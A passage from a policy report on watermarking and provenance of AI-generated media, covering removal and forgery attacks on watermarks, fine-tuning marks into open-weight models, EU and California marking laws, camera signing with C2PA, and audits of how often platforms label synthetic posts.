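Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. In one of their tests, the noise was 1.16 times the size of the mark and *L* was at most 1. At a false positive rate of 1%, the formula then guarantees that every possible detector misses at least 93% of the images. If the noise were only a third of the size of the mark, the guaranteed minimum would drop to 25%. Removing a stronger mark therefore takes more noise, which destroys more of the picture's detail.

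Their experiments showed the same pattern. On 500 photographs and 500 generated images, rebuilding the picture removed three of the four watermarks more than 99% of the time. Only heavy noise removed the fourth, StegaStamp, which noticeably blurred the images even before any attack. Developers of this kind of watermark have to choose between making it hard to see and making it hard to remove.

The theorem does not cover marks that change what the picture shows instead of adding a small disturbance to it. Zhao and colleagues tested one such mark, Tree-Ring, and found that it resisted their attack. Tree-Ring plants a pattern in the generator's starting noise. They suggested that the industry move towards these "semantic" marks, even though they are in a sense slightly visible. Many newer attacks target semantic marks.

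### Attacks and defences since 2025

Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MARKNULL*, attacked nine watermarks covering all three insertion points, with 100 images for each. Their attacker does not know which scheme is in use, cannot query the detector and has no unmarked copy of the image. The attacker has only a public image model that stands in for the original generator. The attack uses that model to estimate the noise the image was generated from, then adjusts the image's internal representation until it is no longer statistically linked to that noise.

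Eight of the watermarks carry a bit string, and for these the table gives the average share of bits the extractor read correctly. Guessing would give 50%. Tree-Ring carries no message, so the last column shows how often the detector still found it at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Treatment | Bits read correctly, average of eight marks | Tree-Ring images still detected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 100% |
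| Blur | 94.6% | 92% |
| JPEG compression | 93.9% | 91% |
| Added noise | 90.5% | 92% |
| Rebuilding with a diffusion model | 78.8% | 78% |
| New attack | 53.1% | 43% |
| New attack, fast version | 57.1% | 63% |

The upper rows support the defenders of watermarks. At the average of 94% of bits correct, an image would pass the 28-of-32 test about 96% of the time, assuming the errors are spread evenly. But results varied widely between watermarks. After JPEG compression, VINE kept 99.7% of its bits intact and HiDDeN only 78%. A law that requires "robust" marking could therefore produce very different results depending on which watermark the provider chooses.

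The average slightly overstates the new attack's success. Two of the eight marks ended at 42% and 43%, below the guessing rate, which pulls the mean towards 50%. A reading well below 50% means that the extractor gets more bits wrong than right, so some signal remains, and a defender who noticed could flip the bits. VINE resisted the attack best, with 65% of its bits still correct, but at that accuracy an image would pass the 28-of-32 test only about 0.4% of the time.

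Cao and colleagues report that their attack had the best average image quality of any they compared, on a composite score they devised. Their set-up favoured the attacker in one respect, because most of the marked images came from Stable Diffusion 2.1, an older open-weight model, and the attacker used a close relative, version 1.5, as a stand-in. The theoretical argument for the attack depends on the two models representing images in the same way, and a company's private generator may be less similar to the stand-in.

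The most important change may be that the attack needs much less computing power. One earlier general-purpose attack took more than 700 seconds per image. The fast version of the new one takes half a second on a data-centre graphics processor and needs little enough memory to run on some consumer cards. The attack also worked on short, low-resolution video clips, where it cut the share of correctly read bits from 100% to 47% for one watermark and 50% for another, with a moderate drop in measured picture quality.

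Defenders have improved as well. *PGID* (2026) describes a more careful way to trace an image back to its starting noise before looking for the watermark. The method restored detection to nearly 100% for every scheme tested, after a removal attack that had cut the detection rates of most standard detectors to almost zero. One scheme, T2SMark, remained fairly detectable without this method, but its hidden message was unreadable. A platform could still have labelled such an image as synthetic, but an investigator could not have used the message to identify the account that made it.

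Cao and colleagues tried a different defence, which looks for traces of the attack. They ran a suspicious image back through a generator and measured how much the rebuilt version differed from it. Attacked images usually differed more, and for one watermark the method caught over 90% of them with few false alarms. It did less well against the fast attack. They compared attacked images only with untouched watermarked ones, so it is unclear how often the method would mistake an ordinary photograph with heavy retouching for an attacked image.

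Neither defence overturns the impossibility argument, since an attacker who learns how a detector works can adapt to it. For a regulator, though, the practical contest between attackers and developers matters more than the theorem, because millions of marked images stay online unchanged for years and developers can sometimes improve the detector in that time. A mark that seemed lost may be readable again within months if the attack hid the signal without destroying it.

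### Forged marks

The opposite attack puts a generator's watermark on a real photograph. The survey *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes robustness from security. A robust mark survives alteration, while a secure scheme lets only authorised parties embed or verify the mark. A scheme can be robust but insecure, which may be the worst combination because a forged mark is then hard to remove.

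In the experiments described in *PGID*, undefended detectors accepted nearly 100% of the forged images as genuinely watermarked. The proposed defence made most forged images fail the test. The binomial formula gives no protection against forgery, because its figure of one in 100,000 is the chance of an accidental match, and a forger copies the pattern on purpose.

Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Watermarking for Autoregressive Image Generation*, studied watermarks for generators that build a picture piece by piece, much as a chatbot builds a sentence. Depending on the watermark, an attacker could either remove it or forge it without inside knowledge of the system. They also describe a less sinister reason to forge a watermark, which is to keep real photographs out of training data. Developers may use watermarks to exclude AI-made pictures from that data,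 so a photographer could alter real photographs to imitate the mark. If many people did this, the mark would become a poor sign that an image is synthetic.

Forged marks could do more damage than missing ones where platforms must act on the provenance data they find, as in China and, from January 2027, in California. A police force embarrassed by genuine footage of a beating could have someone repost a copy with a forged mark. The platform's system might then label the copy as synthetic, without the police having to persuade anyone that it was fake. The person who filmed the beating could respond with the original file, ideally one signed by the camera, but people would already have seen the false label.

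### Text marks in court

The EU's marking duty also covers text, where watermarks are weaker because a writer can reword a passage. In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, Tamim and Khan (2026) asked whether text watermarks could serve as evidence in an American court. They tested two academic schemes, KGW and Unigram, and an open-source version of Google's SynthID-Text.

In one test, a small language model paraphrased 30 texts generated with each of three watermarking schemes, KGW, Unigram and SynthID-Text. Only paraphrases that stayed close to the original meaning were kept. Before paraphrasing, the detectors missed 70% of the marked texts for KGW, 83% for Unigram and 80% for SynthID-Text. Among the texts they did detect, paraphrasing removed the mark in 100 of 100 attempts for KGW, 41 of 41 for Unigram and 58 of 59 for SynthID-Text. The SynthID detector also flagged 10 of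 184 paraphrased human-written texts, a false positive rate of 5.4%. The other two flagged none of 237.

These results call for some caution because the 200 removal attempts all come from the 20 texts that the detectors recognised in the first place, so they are far from independent. The high miss rates may also reflect the particular settings. Tamim and Khan cite a larger benchmark in which SynthID-Text detected 99.8% of unaltered texts and 49.8% after moderate paraphrasing. They did not test Google's own detector.

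The legal point is more reliable than the exact numbers. Federal judges in the United States consider, among other things, whether a method has a known error rate, and two competent studies of the same watermark can report miss rates of 80% and 0.2%. Tamim and Khan concluded that none of the three schemes met more than two of the five factors judges consider. An unstable error rate is much harder to accept when a watermark is used to show that a particular person broke the law than when a platform uses it to add a label, which the platform can correct later.

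### The defence of imperfect marks

Google has more experience than anyone with running a watermark at scale. By October 2025, its SynthID watermark had marked over ten billion images and video frames. Gowal and colleagues concede that "perfect security is impossible" and say that they aimed to make the main attacks as difficult and expensive as possible. They defend watermarking on the grounds that marks survive everyday handling and take effort to remove deliberately. Most people who make synthetic images have no reason to remove the mark.

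The first claim is true of some systems and some kinds of handling. SynthID's designers tested it against many ordinary changes and found it more robust than rival methods that also add a mark to a finished image. They made that comparison at a false positive rate of 0.1%, which would mean 100,000 wrong flags per 100 million unmarked images. A service that scans everything would therefore need a stricter setting and would find fewer marks. The EBU (2026), an association of public broadcasters, reports that SynthID failed to detect a Google-made image after someone photographed it on a screen, and warns that heavy compression or editing can also prevent detection.

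Meta's mark, Content Seal, did worse in an early test by Reuters. According to The Next Web's *Meta’s AI detector can’t catch its own cropped fakes*, the company's public detector verified all 40 original images from Meta's new image generator but missed 55% of them after Reuters cropped them to between a third and a half of their size. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that a heavy crop can remove the signal. However, people often crop pictures without meaning to hide anything.

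The claim about effort is getting weaker. Cao and colleagues generated 20 images with Google's Imagen 3, attacked them, and asked Google's Gemini assistant to check for SynthID. Eight of the nine attacks removed the mark from all 20 images. One of the eight simply rebuilt each image with a diffusion model, a method Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2023. The sample is small, but an attack would be unlikely to succeed on all 20 images if its true success rate were below about 86%.

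The attack did leave traces. At a gentle setting that also succeeded every time, the altered images scored 25.4 decibels on a standard measure of pixel fidelity, where higher is better. Zhao and colleagues kept scores above 30 when removing one of their marks. Someone comparing the altered image with the original might notice a difference, but a voter scrolling past it has no original to compare.

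People without technical skill can also try to remove watermarks. Indicator, a publication on digital deception, noted in May 2026 that websites claiming to remove SynthID already existed. Some of these sites may not work, but customers can now check the results because Google has put SynthID checks into its search engine, browser and assistant. Gowal and colleagues list limits on how often someone can query a detector among the possible protections, but public access makes those limits harder to maintain. California nevertheless requires a free public detection tool. This seems reasonable, since people need access to a detector to benefit from it, but it also lets attackers check whether they have removed a watermark.

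The claim that most users never try to remove watermarks is plausible, but the laboratory studies don't test it, because they measure what happens to images rather than what people do. Even if it is true, watermarks could still miss most deceptive images, because a small group of users could make most of them. Suppose 2% of users strip the marks from their images, and that those 2% make four-fifths of the deceptive ones. A platform could then detect the mark on 95% of all synthetic images and still miss most of the fakes that a provenance mandate is meant to catch. The mark would be most useful for images whose makers meant no harm, such as a joke that strangers later repost as news.

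### More developers, but separate detectors

Use of SynthID, Google's watermark, has grown quickly. OpenAI announced in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (19 May 2026) that it would add SynthID to its images, alongside signed metadata. It extended this to audio on 31 July and began marking text in the EU on 5 October, citing the AI Act. The Korean company Kakao and the voice-cloning firm ElevenLabs are also adopting SynthID, according to Indicator. Meta and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, use their own watermarks.

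When companies share a watermark, one well-tested design replaces several weaker ones, but one successful attack may also work against several companies' output. Companies that share the technique do not yet share a detector. The EBU found in September 2026 that Google's and OpenAI's tools each recognised only their own company's material, and that OpenAI's could not check video. A journalist might have to upload a suspicious picture to four sites. Each extra detector also adds false positives, so four detectors that each wrongly flag one image in 100,000 would together wrongly flag about four in 100,000.

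OpenAI's tool gives no verdict when it finds neither a watermark nor metadata. This caution is reasonable because the absence of a detectable mark can be weak evidence that a picture is real. Suppose, as an invented example, that a picture is as likely to be synthetic as real, 30% of synthetic pictures come from generators whose marks the available tools can read, and the mark survives in 80% of those. The tools would find a mark on only 24% of synthetic pictures, and finding nothing would lower the probability that a picture is synthetic from 50% to about 43%. If every mark survived, that probability would still be about 41%, so adding readable marks to more generators' output would help much more here than making the marks harder to remove.

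## Marking the output of open-weight models

Open-weight models are the hardest generators to cover with readable marks because anyone who downloads the weights controls every step from the request to the finished file, including the marking.

A person running a model at home can leave out a program that marks finished pictures. Because the picture never had a mark, they don't need a removal attack and the picture loses no quality. They can also edit out code that marks output during generation, whether it steers the choice of each word or plants a pattern in the starting noise.

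The developer can instead store the mark in the weights, so that unmodified software produces marked output. *OpenMarkX* (2025), which presents a platform for building and testing watermarks in open-weight models, treats this as the defining requirement for such models.

### Training a mark into an image model

*The Stable Signature* (2023) describes an early method of this kind. It works on latent diffusion models, which compose a picture in compressed form and then pass it to a component called the decoder, which turns it into pixels. The developer retrains only the decoder:

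1. The developer chooses a fixed message, a string of ones and zeros, and uses an extractor, a program that can read such a string from a picture.
2. The model compresses a training image. The decoder under training rebuilds it, and the original decoder rebuilds it too, without a mark.
3. The extractor reads the bits in the new decoder's version. Training then adjusts the decoder so that the bits match the message while the picture stays close to the unmarked version.
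4. The developer repeats this 100 times with four images at a time. The decoder learns to place the signal where brightness and contrast make it hard to see.

Changing the decoder this way takes fewer than 500 images and one minute on a single graphics processor. The rest of the model stays the same, so the method suits many kinds of image generation. Because the process needs so little data and computing time, a developer could give each business customer a decoder with its own message and later tell whose copy had made a picture. Pictures can't be traced this way when the model is a public download, because everyone gets the same file.

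If a minute of training is enough to make a decoder add a watermark, a modest amount of further training may be enough to make it stop. *Stable Signature is Unstable* (2024) deals with this kind of attack, which removes the watermark from the model instead of from each image. One skilled person can then publish the modified weights, and anyone who downloads them can generate unmarked images without knowing anything about watermarks.

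### Marks after further training

Most people who alter an open-weight model probably have no interest in its watermark. They fine-tune it, training it a little further on their own examples, to teach it a style or subject. They may also merge two models by averaging their weights, or compress a model by storing each weight less precisely so that it fits on a smaller computer. Each of these changes the weights that hold the watermark, so the watermark could disappear without anyone trying to remove it.

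*OpenMarkX* measured how well a language model's watermark survived fine-tuning. To help the model keep the mark, the watermark's developers had disturbed its weights during training, in a direction estimated from text with the opposite of the watermark. The detector still found 70% of marked texts after 300 steps of fine-tuning and 37% after 1,500. The figures for the best earlier methods were 48% and 23%.

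The detector still caught some marked text after fine-tuning, but it also flagged 5% of unmarked texts. If a platform checked a million posts, a tenth of them from the marked model, the detector would wrongly flag 45,000. It would correctly flag 70,000 if users had fine-tuned the model for 300 steps, but only 37,000 after 1,500 steps, when most of its flags would be wrong. A platform could hardly use these flags to label individual posts.

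The mark would be more useful to an investigator who has many texts from one account. If the detector's errors are independent and the investigator requires at least three flags among ten texts, the test would catch about 78% of accounts that use the heavily fine-tuned model and wrongly implicate only about 1% of accounts that do not. This helps against a network that posts in bulk, but not when a pupil's classmate makes a single picture.

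A mark's position in the model also affects how easily it can be removed. One earlier approach put the signal in the bias of a language model's output layer, a set of numbers added to the score of each possible next word. Many open models have no such bias, as *OpenMarkX* points out, so an added one is easy to find and delete. *OpenStamp* (2026) instead builds the mark into the weights of the layer that produces the scores, which the model cannot work without. It reports better detection than earlier methods, no loss of text quality, and more resistance to both paraphrasing and later fine-tuning. However, it leaves detection "with statistical guarantees" to future work, which is a serious gap for use in court, where judges ask for a known error rate.

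Image models may behave differently from text models. A picture has far more room for a hidden signal than a paragraph does, which should help. But Stable Signature keeps its signal in one component, which a user can retrain or replace without changing the rest of the model. *OpenMarkX* demonstrates compatible methods on image models too, though its fine-tuning figures are for text.

Fine-tuning for an unrelated purpose is also a mild test of whether a mark survives. Someone who wants to remove the mark can train the model specifically for that, and can check their progress if a public detector exists. Marks in the weights therefore seem useful mainly for covering people who use a model unmodified or alter it for other reasons. That may be a large group, but it excludes anyone who deliberately removes the mark or downloads a copy with the mark already removed.

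### European duties begin with the finished system

The EU's marking duty does not cover developers who publish only a model. *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the law firm Cooley, reports that the first draft of the code of practice nonetheless suggested encoding marks in the weights of open-weight models during training, to make compliance easier for companies that build on these models.

Model developers may choose to sign the final code, and its commitments then apply to their models as appropriate. The code also encourages signatories that provide models to help companies further along the chain, but it defines "encouraged" measures as optional. According to the European Commission, about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July 2026.

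Under the European rule, a company that builds an app on someone else's model may rely on the developer's mark but remains responsible for the result. Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026) concludes that many such companies will need technical help from their vendors. A company that has downloaded free weights may have no vendor to ask, but it can still add its own watermark, and the rule applies to its commercial services wherever the weights came from.

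Signed metadata is less reliable when a model runs on the user's own computer. A digital signature proves where a file came from only if the signing key is secret. If a developer ships the key with a downloadable program, a user may be able to extract it and sign anything, including a real photograph they want to pass off as synthetic. The code therefore excuses signatories from keeping the key confidential in settings that do not permit it, such as local deployment. This concession is realistic, but it leaves the watermark as the main safeguard, and the user can change the program that adds it.

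The news-media standards body IPTC (2026) notes that signatories' terms and conditions must also prohibit users from intentionally stripping metadata. This gives a company grounds to close a customer's account, but it has much less force against someone who got the weights from a third party, never agreed to the terms and has no account.

### California's duties for publishers, licensees and hosts

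California has gone further with SB 1000, which became law on 30 September 2026 and took effect immediately. It removed the visible-label option and the threshold of one million monthly users. According to the text published by the news organisation CalMatters (2026), the Act now covers anyone who produces a generative system that is publicly accessible in the state. This appears to include a hobbyist who posts a modified image model for download. However, small developers can direct users to someone else's verification tool instead of running their own.

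The mark must be permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove", but only to the extent that this is technically feasible. The Build (2026), a software blog, argued before the final vote that no open-weight model can meet that standard of permanence, because users can remove the mark by training the model further. On this view, either the feasibility clause exempts open-weight models altogether or publishing them in California becomes illegal.

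Under a more moderate reading, the developer must include the most durable mark that is feasible, even though a determined user could erase it. This reading gives both parts of the sentence some effect. It would also make research on marks that survive fine-tuning a kind of legal standard, because a developer who used an obviously weaker method would have to explain why. But it is unclear from the statute which reading is correct, which is hard on a hobbyist who cannot afford a lawyer.

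SB 1000 also replaced the duty to revoke a licence when a licensee disables marking. Under the new process, described in Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), the provider must tell licensees about their duties when it grants the licence. If the provider knows that an identifiable licensee has altered the system so that it no longer complies, the provider has 72 hours to end the licensee's permission or send a notice. A licensee who receives a notice has 96 hours to repair the system or stop using it, including any copies, and must report which it did. If no satisfactory report arrives, the provider must inform the state's Attorney General.

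The notice option deals with part of an objection that The Build had raised. Developers often publish code and weights under standard open-source licences, such as Apache or MIT, that they cannot revoke, but they can still send a notice. However, a developer whose model people download anonymously will rarely know who has changed it or where to send the notice, and the Act expressly says that providers need not monitor or investigate what licensees do. The process should work for a company with a few dozen business customers, but it will have almost no effect on models that anyone can download.

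The duty on hosting sites could matter more, because many people get their models from a few places. From 1 January 2027, under the law reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 853* (2025), a site that offers weights or source code for download may not knowingly make available a generator that fails to add the required marks. The rule has no size threshold and no stated exception for older models. SB 1000 has made even the smallest developers subject to the marking rules, so sites now have to consider more than a few large companies' models.

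Hosting sites might respond crudely. The Build expects them to use filters, block Californian visitors or require uploaders to attest to compliance, rather than check each model carefully. The word "knowingly" protects a site that has no reason to suspect a model, but it may also discourage the site from checking. The clause that multiplies the Act's $5,000 penalty by the number of days names generator providers, large platforms and device makers but not hosting sites, so they may face less financial pressure than it first appears.

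A site can test for a mark built into a model's weights fairly easily by generating some pictures and running the matching detector. If accompanying code adds the mark instead, the site must decide whether weights that users can run without that code comply. The hosting duty may therefore push developers towards building marks into the weights, even though the Act does not name a technique.

| Rule | Who must act | Effect once someone has copied the weights |
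|---|---|---|
| EU marking duty | Provider of a finished system | Still binds a company that builds a public tool on the copy, but not a private user of the raw model |
| Terms required by the EU code | Users who accepted the terms | Little effect on people who got the weights elsewhere |
| California's marking duty | Anyone who produces a publicly accessible generator | Applies to someone who publishes an altered version, but not to purely private use |
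| California's licensee process | Identifiable licensees who disabled marking | No practical effect on anonymous downloaders |
| California's hosting duty, from 2027 | Sites offering weights or code | Can remove known unmarked versions from the site, but not from users' computers |

In practice, no rule in the table would affect the mayoral candidate's opponent, who works alone on his own computer with a model he downloaded last year. A hosting duty could still make the same model harder for other people to find. That would help much more if most people gave up once the usual sites stopped offering it than if a search turned up another copy in minutes.

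### How the quality of open models changes the risk

The harm from unmarked output depends on how capable open-weight models are. Suppose that open video generators trail the best commercial ones by a year. Someone who wants the most convincing fake would have to use a commercial service, which can mark the file and keep a record of the request. A year later, open models would offer the same quality without a mark. The lag gives platforms and voters some time to adapt to each improvement, but they will have less time if open models catch up. Developers also cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it.

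For the deceptive video, the comparison with the best commercial model is also somewhat misleading, because the open model only needs to fool voters who watch a short, compressed clip on a phone. Once it can, further progress in commercial models gives the consultant little reason to accept a mark.

Sexual images do harm even when they look fake, so a lag in the realism of open-weight models hardly protects the pupil.

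### Signing genuine recordings

Because marking every fake looks impossible, some people now hope to mark genuine recordings instead. When a camera or phone captures a recording, it can compute a short fingerprint of the file and use a secret key stored on the device to sign the fingerprint along with details such as the time. Anyone with the matching public key can then check whether the file has been altered since. If nearly all genuine recordings carried such signatures, viewers could treat unsigned recordings with suspicion, and removing a watermark from a fake would no longer matter.

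Honest photographers have a reason to keep the signature on their photos. An open-weight model cannot produce a valid signature without access to a trusted key, however realistic its pictures become.

California will require cameras, phones and voice recorders first produced for sale in the state from 1 January 2028 to embed the manufacturer's name, the device's name and version, and the time and date by default, according to CalMatters' text of AB 853. Users must have a choice about including this information. The duty applies only to the extent that it is technically feasible and consistent with widely adopted standards. The required details do not include a signature, and without one anybody could type in the name of a camera, so the protection depends on the standard that manufacturers follow. In IPTC's reading, C2PA is the only technology that meets the European code's criteria for signed,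 time-stamped metadata.

The signature also has to survive publication. From January 2027, platforms with more than two million monthly users must show provenance data, and they may not knowingly strip it where keeping it is technically feasible. Editing software also needs to preserve this data, or a newspaper that crops a signed photograph will publish it without the signature.

Partial adoption of camera signatures does little to help identify synthetic clips. Suppose that 10% of the clips on a platform are synthetic and that none of these has a valid camera signature. If 5% of genuine clips arrive with a readable signature, an unsigned clip has a 10.5% chance of being synthetic, barely above the original 10%. The chance rises to about 18% when half of genuine clips are signed and 53% when 90% are. It exceeds 90% only when around 99% are signed. If 80% of devices sign and 80% of those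 signatures survive editing and upload, only 64% of genuine clips arrive signed, and an unsigned clip is still about three times as likely to be genuine as synthetic.

Replacing old equipment will take years. If people replace their devices evenly over four years, only half of the devices in use in California would meet the rule by the start of 2030, and recordings also come from places with no such law. During that period, a signature can help a news agency or a court prove that a clip is genuine, but a missing signature should count for very little as evidence that a clip is fake.

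Treating unsigned material as doubtful too early would hurt people with older or cheaper phones and put pressure on those who have good reasons to switch signing off. Someone who films a police beating, for example, may not want the file to reveal the device and the exact time. The required details do not include the owner's name, but in a small crowd they might be enough to identify who was filming. Without the signature, however, the police could more easily dismiss the footage as a fake.

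A valid signature also proves less than many viewers will assume. It shows that a device recorded something, which could be a screen showing a fake. Photographing a screen can also defeat a watermark detector, so someone who photographs a fake with a signing camera might get a picture with a valid signature and no readable AI mark, which would be more persuasive than the original fake. Manufacturers could add depth measurements or other evidence about the scene, but this would make devices more expensive and record more about the people who use them.

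Signing photographs at capture could make leaks of intimate images more harmful. When a former partner leaks a real private photograph, the person in it can sometimes limit the damage by saying it is a deepfake. A signature with a date and a device name would take away that defence.

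## Audits of labelling by platforms and generators

Cameras and commercial AI generators can record a file's origin in the same format, Content Credentials. Viewers learn from that record only if a platform reads it and displays a label. Since 2025, journalists and researchers have tested how often platforms do this, mostly by uploading AI-made files and looking for the label.

### From a signed file to a visible label

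C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the technical specification, describes how a program attaches the record to a file and how another program checks it:

1. The camera, generator or editing program writes statements about the file, called assertions. One might name the tool and another might state that AI made the picture.
2. It computes a hash of the content, a short string that changes if the content changes at all. The hash ties the statements to this particular file.
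3. It lists the assertions in a "claim" and signs the claim with a secret key. The assertions, claim and signature together form a manifest, which usually sits inside the file.
4. If someone edits the file in a compatible program, that program adds another manifest and keeps the earlier one, so the file carries its own history.
5. A verifier checks the signature and the certificate behind it, then recomputes the hash and compares it with the one in the manifest.

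The check fails if someone alters the picture, because the hash no longer matches, or if someone rewrites the statement about AI. But anyone can delete the whole manifest, which leaves an ordinary file with no trace of the deletion. The check also shows only who signed the statements and whether they have changed since, not whether they are true.

Uploading a file often deletes its manifest. Platforms compress uploaded files, which creates new files, and commonly drop metadata to save bandwidth and protect users' privacy (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025, *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*). Copying the old manifest into the compressed file would not be enough, because the old hash would not match the new content. The platform would have to sign a new manifest that records the compression. As a fallback, the standard lets a verifier use a watermark or fingerprint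 to find a copy of the manifest in a database, but only if someone has stored one there.

Even if compression strips a file's provenance manifest, a platform can read the manifest first and add its own label. Losing the manifest therefore matters most later, when someone downloads the post and uploads it elsewhere.

Viewers see a label on an AI-made post only if five steps succeed: the generator marks the file, the file reaches the platform with the mark intact, the platform can read the mark's format, it decides that the content needs a label, and it puts the label where people look. If each step worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, viewers would see a label on about 59% of AI-made posts.

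### Upload tests

In the simplest test, The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), journalists made one video with OpenAI's Sora app, confirmed that it carried Content Credentials and posted it on eight platforms using the default settings. All eight stripped the credentials. Only YouTube gave viewers any notice, a label reading "Altered or synthetic content" that they saw only if they opened the video's description.

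Indicator ran a much larger test in October 2025. Over three weeks it published 516 posts containing AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label output from their own generators, and TikTok labelled only content made with its in-app tool. A leading figure in C2PA told Indicator that many platforms read the credentials but sometimes use them only internally.

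In March 2026 Indicator repeated its audit with more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. All the platforms except Instagram had improved. Labelling depended on the generator, the platform and even the device used for the upload.

IPTC traced much of this pattern to incompatible metadata. Google and OpenAI wrote Content Credentials, though in different versions of the standard, while Meta wrote an ordinary metadata field. LinkedIn apparently read only Content Credentials, so it labelled everything from Google and OpenAI and nothing from Meta. Pinterest read both formats but missed Google's more complex version. Each platform therefore missed one of the three generators, which would explain why both scored 67%.

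Version mismatches are likely to recur. C2PA released new versions of its specification in September 2024, May 2025 and January 2026, and a verifier needs to support only one of them. It may treat a manifest that uses features from another version as having unknown provenance.

*Drowning in AI Slop* reports an upload test run on 21 September 2026, after the EU's labelling duty took effect but before the marking deadline for older generators. The researchers used ten popular tools to make 17 photorealistic images and videos of a person walking down a street, then posted them from an empty account. After 24 hours, the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%).

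| Platform | Labelled in March 2026 | Labelled in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 15 of 105 | 14 of 17 |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 |
| YouTube | About half | 5 of 8 |

The two tests used different mixes of tools, so small differences between the columns mean little, but Instagram's rise is too large to explain that way. According to IPTC, Instagram seemed not to check Content Credentials at all in March. In September it labelled every file from Google and OpenAI, so Meta appears to have fixed a fault within six months.

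Many of the labelling failures that remained in September also look fixable. Of the 59 uploads, 52 carried some machine-readable signal, and the platforms missed 18 of those. If they had read every signal, they would have labelled 54 of the 59 uploads, or 92%. Seven of the 18 misses involved two tools, Kling AI and HappyHorse, that use a metadata field called "AIGC" instead of Content Credentials. IPTC recommends that generators write their disclosure in both of the formats it examined, which takes little effort and would help with platforms that read only one.

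Other misses are harder to excuse. *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (The News International, 2026) reports that TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026. Two months later, TikTok failed to label either OpenAI file, though both had verifiable credentials. YouTube labelled all of OpenAI's material in March but missed an OpenAI video in September. Regulators probably need to repeat such tests regularly, since a platform that passes one may fail the next after the platform or the generator changes its software.

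The researchers also downloaded their posts where the platform allowed it. Most of the original metadata was missing, but the watermarks that Google's and OpenAI's tools detect had generally survived. TikTok was the only platform that consistently wrote its own AI label into the downloaded file, where another platform could detect it.

### Detectors from the generator companies

A viewer can check unlabelled content with a detector from the company whose generator may have made it. Few generators were ready for this before the law required it. Rijsbosch and colleagues examined 50 widely used image generators and found adequate machine-readable marking in 38% and visible deepfake labels in 8%. They point out that companies have a commercial reason not to mark images, because customers often want pictures that show no sign of AI.

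Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for companies' public detectors of their own AI-generated content after the Californian and European rules took effect on 2 August 2026. They chose thirteen companies with enough users to fall under California's law as it then stood, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Midjourney and ElevenLabs. Seven had no dedicated public detector. Across 243 tests, only one of the available detectors recognised every image made by its own company's tool.

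Indicator published these results on 12 August, so some of the missing tools may have just been late. The detection failures are more worrying. A company's own detector has the easiest task, since the company chose the mark. If it misses some of that company's images, a journalist can't treat a negative result as proof that the company's generator was not involved.

### Deepfakes that other people posted

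Auditors who study other people's posts, instead of making their own files, first have to work out which posts are synthetic and so need a label. For *Drowning in AI Slop*, researchers collected 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in late August 2026. They searched for terms connected with public risks, such as "war", "migrants" and "politician", and terms such as "deepfake" and "madewithai". At least two researchers then examined each post in a random subset of 500.

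The researchers identified 75 deepfakes under the European Commission's definition. Of the 43 that came from the risk-related searches, 14 (33%) carried a platform label. The sample is small. If the 43 were a random draw from all such deepfakes, the true rate could plausibly lie between about 20% and 48%. The median view count was 160,000 among the deepfakes for which the researchers had this figure.

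The researchers counted a post as synthetic only if they saw clear signs that it was, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes. This could make the measured labelling rate too high or too low, depending on whether platforms detect those fakes by their hidden marks.

Viewers also don't always see the labels that platforms apply. Only 60% of Instagram's AI labels and 82% of YouTube's were directly visible, and viewers had to open the post's description to see the rest. If the 60% applied to the September upload test, in which Instagram labelled 82% of files, people scrolling past would have seen a label on about half the files. Instagram could fix this by moving the labels out of the description.

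Less is known about audio. Lee (2026), in *Music streaming platforms failed to label AI-generated songs, leaked report shows*, wrote on 7 December 2026 that Deezer, Tidal, Apple Music, Spotify and YouTube had left well-known AI artists unlabelled. The EU's marking duty had begun to apply to older generators five days earlier, but the work behind the leaked report probably predates that deadline, so it is weak evidence about the duty's effect. It does show that labels were missing even for artists whom the services could have identified by name.

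### Why cooperative tests overstate coverage

An upload test measures what happens when someone uses a mainstream tool, doesn't alter the file and isn't trying to pass it off as real. The mayoral candidate's opponent uses a less common tool, alters the file and wants people to believe it is real, so it may carry no mark for the platform to read.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Let *m* be the share of synthetic posts that arrive with a readable mark, *r* the share of those that the platform labels, and *d* the share of unmarked posts that it labels anyway, because the uploader declared them or a classifier recognised them. The overall labelling rate is then:

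*m* × *r* + (1 − *m*) × *d*

In the September test, platforms labelled 34 of the 52 uploads that carried machine-readable marks, so we estimate *r*, the labelling rate for marked posts, at 65%. Suppose that *d*, the rate for unmarked posts, is 10%. If 90% of ordinary AI posts arrive with a mark, raising *r* to 100% would increase their overall labelling rate from about 60% to 91%. If only 30% of deceptive posts arrive with a mark, the same change would increase their overall rate from about 27% to 37%.

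The 10%, 90% and 30% figures are invented. Nobody outside the platforms knows *m* for deceptive posts, and tests with cooperative generators can't reveal it, because the auditors choose the tools. The gap between 61% of test uploads and 33% of risk-related deepfakes is consistent with deceptive posts carrying fewer marks, but doesn't prove it, because some of the deepfakes were older and their generators may never have marked anything.

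Auditors could learn more by running Google's and OpenAI's detectors on the 29 unlabelled deepfakes, since those companies' watermarks usually survive an upload. A positive result would mean the platform had missed a watermark it might have been able to read. A negative result would not show whether the maker had removed the watermark or used a tool that never added one.

The value of *d* may be rising. The two files from the tool Luma carried a visible logo but no machine-readable signal, yet Instagram labelled the image and YouTube labelled the video. YouTube had introduced an internal detection system in May 2026. Such systems are the main way to label a fake whose maker does not cooperate, but they lead to more mistakes.

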